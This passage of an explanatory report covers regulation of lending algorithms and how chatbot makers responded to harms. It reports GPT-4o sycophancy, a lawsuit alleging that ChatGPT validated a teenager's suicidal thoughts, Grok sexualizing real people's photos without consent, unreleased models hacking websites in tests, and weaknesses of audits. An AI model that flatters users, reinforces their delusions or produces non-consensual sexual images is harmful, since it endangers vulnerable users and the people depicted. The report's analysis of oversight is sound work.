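In a rule dated April 22, 2026, the CFPB ended its use of disparate impact. It removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and declared that the act doesn't recognize disparate-impact liability, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, the law firm Husch Blackwell reported. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August.

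Lenders still must not discriminate intentionally, and they must still send adverse-action notices. The Fair Housing Act also applies to mortgage lenders. But the federal rule no longer gives most other lenders a reason to look for a less discriminatory model.

Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in Washington, D.C., in May. One of the plaintiffs, BLDS, is a statistics firm that had worked on the Upstart monitorship. The plaintiffs didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and the written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor. The blog expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court, which may well side with the CFPB because the act lacks the wording that usually supports disparate-impact claims. The other lawsuit, the October suit that Rouzer announced,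 is before a federal court in Massachusetts.

Even if the plaintiffs win, lenders that stop testing now may face little risk under the federal act. The act protects companies that relied in good faith on an official rule, even if a court later strikes it down.

States can still enforce their own laws. Massachusetts brought its case against Earnest partly under its consumer protection law, and FBT Gibbons' *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* described the case as one of several state actions that followed the federal cutback. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules that cover lending, housing and employment. A national lender may find it simpler to test one model for every state than to keep a separate one for the states that still enforce disparate impact. But it could avoid those states, or decide that a $2.5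 million settlement costs less than changing its model.

### Insurance scores in Colorado

Insurers also use credit records to set prices. They must tell customers when a credit report leads to a worse rate, but a 2007 Supreme Court decision narrowed that duty. An insurer doesn't have to notify a new customer whose price is no higher than it would have been if the company had ignored her credit, so she may never learn that she would have paid less with a better credit record.

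In 2007 the Federal Trade Commission reported that credit-based scores predicted car insurance claims, and that Black and Hispanic customers tended to have lower scores. The commission tried to build a model that predicted claims equally well with smaller differences between groups, but failed. Such a model may be possible today, since insurers now have more data and better search methods. But a less discriminatory alternative may not exist for every scoring system.

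Colorado passed a law in 2021 that requires insurers to test for unfair discrimination when they use outside data, algorithms and predictive models. A worse outcome for one group breaks the law only if it goes beyond what the data's relationship to insurance losses and costs can reasonably justify.

In 2023 Colorado published a draft testing rule for life insurers. An insurer would estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then compare approval rates. A statistically significant gap of at least 5 percentage points would trigger further tests to find the variables responsible. If an insurer approved 90% of White applicants and 84% of Black applicants, it would have to investigate, even though the ratio of the two rates, 0.93, is well above the 0.8 minimum under the four-fifths rule. The draft set a similar 5% threshold for prices.

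Colorado doesn't appear to have finalized that draft. It did adopt rules on how life insurers must govern their models and report to the state, and it extended them to car and health insurers in October 2025. No insurer's test results seem to be public. The duty may have led insurers to drop unfair variables before the state examined them, but customers have no figures showing whether it did.

### Credit scores in Europe

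European law gives people stronger rights to challenge an automated decision. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are made solely by a computer and seriously affect someone. When it permits such a decision, the person can usually ask for a human to review it and can contest it.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, had argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. Under the ruling, a scoring company can't escape the EU's rule on automated decisions just because someone else sends the refusal, a division of roles that American vendors have used to avoid responsibility.

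But companies can still describe the score as only one factor in a decision. SCHUFA said after the ruling that most of its clients considered its scores important but not usually decisive on their own. A bank may be able to avoid the restriction by giving other information more weight, much as New York employers can avoid an audit. SCHUFA also announced a simpler score based on 12 criteria, which should let people see how their points add up but would not necessarily be fairer.

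In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that an Austrian woman was entitled to a clear explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to assess her credit. A mobile phone company had refused her a contract costing €10 a month because of the automated assessment. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but Dun & Bradstreet could show how far a change in her data would have altered the result. If it claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides what she can see.

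Such an explanation could tell the American applicant in the earlier example that paying down her balances would lower her predicted risk from 20% to 6% and get her the loan. It would be more useful than a list of reasons, though she would still need the lender to keep the same model until she reapplied. No published study seems to have measured whether either ruling has changed approval rates or made scores more accurate.

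The EU's AI Act adds duties for companies that build or use AI systems for credit scoring, or for assessing risk or setting prices in life and health insurance. These duties include checking data for bias, keeping records and providing human oversight. They were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and national governments both backed a new date of December 2, 2027.

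A scoring system already on the market when the duties begin generally won't have to meet them unless its design changes significantly afterward. A lender could therefore put off complying by keeping its old model, even if a newer one would treat applicants more fairly.

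## Does the same pressure work on consumer chatbots?

A lender's model gives each applicant a score, so an auditor can count approvals and compare groups. A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT writes a new reply to every message, so it has no approval rate to compare. An auditor first has to decide which replies are harmful, and someone else reading the same conversation may disagree.

Chatbots change quickly, so audits of them soon go out of date. OpenAI made five major updates to its GPT-4o model in about a year. Harm is also hard to count, because a person who acts on a chatbot's bad advice may already have been ill or desperate, and few people outside the company can read the conversation.

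Chatbot companies should be more responsive than tenant-screening companies because the people their products affect are usually their customers, who, unlike rental applicants, can switch to a rival.

### An update that flattered people

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it told users what they seemed to want to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Users shared screenshots of its over-the-top praise. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

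Users' ratings were probably part of the cause. OpenAI had used ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to help train the update, and it thinks that this and other changes weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but users in a small A/B test liked it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it sided with the users and released the update.

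A small trial is also likely to miss rare harm. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Suppose flattery led one user in 100,000 to do something dangerous in a given week. That would be 5,000 people, but a trial with 50,000 users would have a 61% chance of including none of them (0.99999^50,000).

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch. Outsiders can't see whether it does so, but they can test the chatbot. A reporter for CNN (2025) did this after the rollback, though with only one question, which is weak evidence. She asked ChatGPT whether she was a god, and it replied that no evidence supports any human being literally a deity.

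Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran a much more careful test. They held 56 conversations, each 20 turns long, with GPT-4o and its successor, GPT-5. Another AI model played a user drifting into mania, conspiracy theories or pseudoscience, and research assistants graded the replies. In ChatGPT itself, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behavior per turn as GPT-5, with severe cases weighted more heavily. GPT-5 still flattered users and rarely pushed back. The graders agreed only moderately, but the main results held whichever grader's scores the researchers used.

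Kirgis and colleagues ran half of the conversations through the API, the connection software developers use. Most researchers test the API because they can automate it. The gap between the two models was wider in the API, so an auditor who tested only the API would have overstated the improvement for ordinary users. When the team retested the same API model two months later, its behavior had reversed.

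The study suggests that the version OpenAI went back to was still quite sycophantic, and that OpenAI could do better. It doesn't measure the effect of the April rollback, because it has no results for the withdrawn update.

Later models have the same problem. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight current models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and found them often sycophantic by default. About 94% of the failures came after the first reply, so a one-question check would miss nearly all of them. Telling the models to prioritize accuracy reduced the flattery but made them colder toward users who deserved support, a harm that an audit measuring only flattery would miss. With the instruction, the share of conversations in which GPT-6 Astra failed such users rose from 0.9% to 15.5%, and the share for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 5.5% to 41.8%.

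Improvements may not last either. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 to 1.83 between two generations, then fell to 1.48 in the next.

### Parental controls after the Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on August 26, alleging that the chatbot had validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. The day the lawsuit was filed, the company said it would introduce parental controls, and it released them 34 days later, on September 29.

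The same-day statement suggests that OpenAI was already planning the controls, though the suit may have sped up that work. That September, senators and the FTC were also questioning chatbot companies about children.

A parent who links her account to her child's can block ChatGPT at certain hours and switch off features such as memory. OpenAI may also alert her if it detects signs that the child is in serious distress. But the child must agree to the link and can remove it later, though OpenAI then tells the parent. A *Washington Post* columnist who tried the controls that autumn got around them in minutes by logging out and opening a new account.

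He was testing whether a child could evade the controls, not whether ChatGPT now responds better to a suicidal teenager. No published study seems to have measured whether teenagers with linked accounts are safer. The controls also don't help a teenager whose parents don't know he confides in a chatbot.

OpenAI added a set of protections called ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. In October, eight states sued the company, alleging that it had designed ChatGPT to win users' trust by being agreeable and then reinforced their delusions, gave them dangerous medical advice and helped them plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that many rival products lack its protections for young users. Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reported that the states want financial penalties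 and court-ordered safeguards. The new protections didn't end the legal pressure on OpenAI, though the suits don't prove that the protections failed.

### Character.AI and minors

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters, some of them romantic. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, became attached to one of its chatbots and died by suicide. The company responded at first with warnings, a separate model for teenagers and reports for parents.

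Two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, tested the product after those changes. In September 2025 they reported 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours of conversations in which adults used accounts registered to children, or about one every four and a half minutes. The groups campaign for stricter rules and decided for themselves what counted as harmful, but even a much lower count would mean the changes had not done enough.

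In late October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. The ban took effect by November 25, 13 months after Garcia sued. By then more families had sued and the FTC had demanded information. Senators had also introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors the day before the announcement. The company said minors made up less than 10% of its users, so it could afford the ban.

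Anyone can check that a Character.AI account registered to a 15-year-old no longer offers open-ended chat. Counting the minors who pass as adults or have moved to another companion app is much harder, and no outside study seems to have measured either group. Meta's settlement over young users at least limits how often its age checks may mistake teenagers for adults, whereas Character.AI set its own rule and can change it.

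### Grok's image editing

At the end of 2025, users were asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. On December 28, Grok produced a sexualized image of two young girls, and xAI said nothing about it for days, according to Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026).

On January 9, xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers, who would be easier to identify if they misused it. Experts, regulators and victims told Fortune (2026) that this was no solution. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation. On January 14, which was 17 days after the image of the girls, the xAI-owned social network X announced that the Grok account there could no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit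 image generation in Grok*).

Of the four fixes, this one got the best outside test. For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and asked Grok for sexualized versions, warning it that the people shown had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January, according to *Grok AI produces sexualized images in recent tests despite new restrictions*, and with 29 of 43 (67%) in a second round late that month. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten, so Grok may not have improved between the rounds.

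The curbs reduced what the public could see. *Grok still produces sexualized images*, in the Irish Examiner, reports that Grok's account on X was no longer producing the same flood of images, but the separate chatbot was still making them. xAI replied to detailed questions with "Legacy Media Lies". Rival chatbots refused the same or similar requests from Reuters, so xAI can't easily argue that the problem had no solution.

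*Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reported on a think tank's analysis in which most of the user-generated Grok content from mid-January showed nudity or sexual activity. This is weaker evidence about the fix, because an explicit image may show an imaginary person or a consenting adult.

### Do customers punish a harmful chatbot or reward it?

The four episodes only partly support relying on customers to hold chatbot companies accountable. The argument for doing so is that these companies need people to keep using their products, and anyone a chatbot embarrasses or misleads can quickly switch to a competitor's. The companies also hear customers' complaints directly, without waiting for a lawsuit or an audit.

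| Change | People mainly harmed | Time to the main change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o rollback | Users of all ages | 3 days after release |
| Grok's editing limits | People in the photographs | 17 days after the image of the girls |
| ChatGPT's parental controls | Teenage users | 34 days after the lawsuit |
| Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats | Teenage users | 13 months after the lawsuit |

OpenAI moved fastest when ordinary customers disliked the product. But the rollback was also the easiest change to make, since OpenAI had the earlier version ready, and we can't tell from four cases with different starting points which of these explains the speed. With Grok, the customers were the people asking for the images. A woman whose photograph they used might never have opened Grok, so she couldn't put pressure on the company by leaving, and governments had to apply it instead.

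Users may also reward a product for the behavior that harms them. OpenAI's ratings and A/B test both favored the flattering update. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that it brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers within days. They may have missed its warmth or writing style more than its flattery, but the model they got back did worse than GPT-5 in the audit by Kirgis and colleagues. People have especially little reason to leave a chatbot that confirms their delusions.

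The best evidence against this argument is an experiment with 1,500 people in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). Participants made economic and social choices, such as how to invest or how much to give away, and some discussed them first with a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the choice a person already favored than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together after using it than those who had no chatbot, probably because they still learned something from it.

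Conlon and Schwardmann gave other participants a chatbot instructed to be even more sycophantic. These participants found it less useful and enjoyable, and there was weak evidence that they were somewhat less willing to use it again. If customers kept rewarding extra flattery, companies should have been supplying more of it. But when the researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, they found no sign that newer models were more sycophantic.

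An earlier experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues seems to contradict this. Participants preferred a sycophantic chatbot to one that challenged them, even though the sycophantic one left them less willing to repair a quarrel. The two results are compatible if people like moderate flattery but dislike more. Competition would then stop companies from going far beyond a moderate amount, but it wouldn't push them to flatter less. An experiment on investing and donations also can't show what happens to a lonely person who talks to a chatbot every night for months.

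### The FTC's subpoenas

On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. An agency spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the FTC had been investigating possible consumer protection violations since that summer (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026).

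The FTC acted after unreleased models had hacked websites during tests, which is a very different problem from a chatbot flattering its user. But the agency is also interested in marketing, which is relevant to consumer chatbots because it can act against unfair or deceptive practices. If a company advertised a chatbot as safe for teenagers while its own tests showed otherwise, the subpoenas might uncover both the advertisement and the tests. An outside auditor could find the chatbot's harmful replies, but not what the company knew about them.

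*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation also covers METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. An evaluator's files could be valuable evidence, but small research groups may be less willing to test models if doing so can expose them to a federal investigation.

On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how its models are designed. The company was pitching its shares to investors that day, and a company selling shares has good legal reasons to mention anything that might go wrong. The statement shows that Anthropic takes the possibility of such an order seriously, but it isn't a promise to change anything.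 The FTC has not announced any finding against either company.

If the FTC finds a violation, it will probably seek an order that restricts the company's future conduct. Users can't sue under the FTC Act themselves.

### Outside auditors under the White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The signers are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Character.AI is not among them.

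The companies agreed to set up internal controls on their most advanced models and an internal team to check those controls. An independent outside auditor will then assess whether the controls work. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the controls cover what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, including risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Companies must also try to prevent their models from breaking into computer systems.

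The accord doesn't call for tests of advice to teenagers, emotional dependence or sexualized images, so ChatGPT and Grok could have caused the same harm while their makers passed an audit of hacking and weapons risks. An auditor could stretch "behave as intended" to cover a chatbot that flatters a delusional user, since OpenAI's rules discourage sycophancy.

The auditor reports to an independent committee of the company's board. The published terms don't entitle users, researchers or the public to see the findings. The companies appear to choose their own auditors, which creates the same conflict of interest as in New York.

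In December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They also aim to have the board committees review compliance by the January date. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could hire an auditor on time and still have no results when it releases its next model.

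The accord gives consumers no new rights. A parent can't demand an audit of the chatbot her son uses, see the result, or claim compensation if the company ignores it. Trump called the commitments morally binding, and the accord acknowledges that governments may eventually turn them into law. Until then, a user's best protection may be the ordinary rule against deception. If a company advertised that it had passed an audit it had failed, the FTC or a state could sue.
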